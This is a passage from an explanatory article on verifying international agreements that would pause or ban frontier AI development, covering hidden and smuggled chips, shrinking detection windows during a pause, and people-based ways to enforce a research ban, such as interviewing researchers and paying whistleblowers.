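The newer total is a projection, and the real one could easily be 40 or 60 million. The times could also be about half as long if a developer could do all its training in a less precise 8-bit format, which is about twice as fast. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines an H100-equivalent by its speed in that format. To limit the hidden stock to 300,000 out of 50 million, inspectors would have to find 99.4 per cent.

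The scale of smuggling suggests that even 98.5 per cent would be difficult to achieve. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, was about 3 per cent of the world's stock at the time. Under an agreement, the Chinese government could help find these chips, but it would also be better placed than any other government to hide them.

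Chinese-made chips pose a similar problem, because American and Taiwanese sales records may not show where they went. Huawei supplied 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi, or about 3 per cent of the quarter's sales. If China had left half of them out of a declaration, that omission alone would have equalled nearly 1.5 per cent of sales.

However, hidden chips are less useful if they are scattered. A set of 300,000 actual H100s would use about 210 megawatts, and their data centres would use about twice that in total. Inspectors would probably notice a single secret site this large. If the owner split the chips between 100 sites, each would use only about 4 megawatts, but the chips would have to train a model together over long distances. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* notes that the largest successful run of this kind was only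 about 0.1 per cent of the scale of a frontier model.

That record is reassuring for now, but most developers have had little reason to scatter their chips, and a government hiding from inspectors would have a strong reason to do so. The estimate of 96 days therefore applies best to chips at one secret site or a few well-connected sites. Chips at smaller sites could still run copies of an existing model or carry out research experiments.

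### Less time to respond each year

The growing number of chips also affects an agreement that both sides are keeping. In his November 2026 paper, Gan argues that agreements to pause AI development "have a clock". Suppose two countries stop improving their best models but keep building data centres for ordinary use. If one of them secretly resumes development in the second year, it has more chips than it would have had in the first, so it reaches the other's level sooner. The other country then has less time to discover the breach and restart its own work.

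In Gan's main example, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months two years later. A shorter warning period requires closer monitoring, which costs more. After 18.9 months, the warning period falls below 6.9 months, and monitoring then costs more than the agreement is worth to at least one side. The agreement could last 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, or 25.5 months if the two countries did equal amounts of safety research and each could verify the other's.

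All three periods are much shorter than the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's plan. But Gan intends the numbers as an illustration, and some of them come from that project's own scenario. He assumes that computing power doubles every six months, whereas a tripling in a year means doubling about every seven and a half months. Slower growth would give an agreement longer to run. The limits on chip production that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose could slow growth further, but they would also restrict ordinary uses of AI.

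The argument matters most for countries that are close to equal. If the trailing country had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. China's small share of the world's chips may therefore make an agreement easier to sustain now than later.

The time needed to turn plutonium into a bomb changes little from year to year, so the IAEA can keep the same target for timely detection for decades. AI inspectors, by contrast, would have to work faster each year, or governments would have to prepare their responses in advance.

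### Limits on research

Counting chips does even less to enforce a ban on research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the new methods behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out around half of those methods with fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher, who is also the lead author of the draft ban, knows of no way to reliably find every cluster of that size.

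However, a new method often has to work on a much larger scale before it is useful, and many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones. A secret team would therefore eventually need more chips. If it tried to use a monitored data centre, inspectors could review the training code for undeclared methods. They would miss a team with its own large secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem.

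He lists 28 ways to verify or support a ban on research, and many of the most practical involve people. Perhaps tens of thousands of researchers have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough that inspectors could interview many of them. Governments could also pay whistleblowers. The American financial regulator gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The Soviet biological weapons programme is an encouraging precedent, because a defector revealed what inspections might have missed.

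Relying on informants will become less effective as AI systems do more of the research. A project with 500 employees has 500 possible informants, while one run mostly by AI may have very few. Inspectors could respond by using AI to screen a declared company's code and its models' output for banned work. The software could report only suspected violations, so that human inspectors saw little else. But a skilled programmer might disguise banned work well enough to fool it.

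Scher guesses that a ban would cut frontier research effort to 1 to 10 per cent of its earlier level, mainly because most companies and researchers obey the law. He calls the figure speculative. Even if it is roughly right, the remaining work would probably include the secret government projects that worry other states most.

The more intrusive methods on Scher's list include monitoring software on researchers' computers, lie detectors, sting operations and reviews of papers before publication. He warns that governments could use these methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Protected channels for whistleblowers are much less intrusive and need no new technology, so governments could set them up well before agreeing on the rest.
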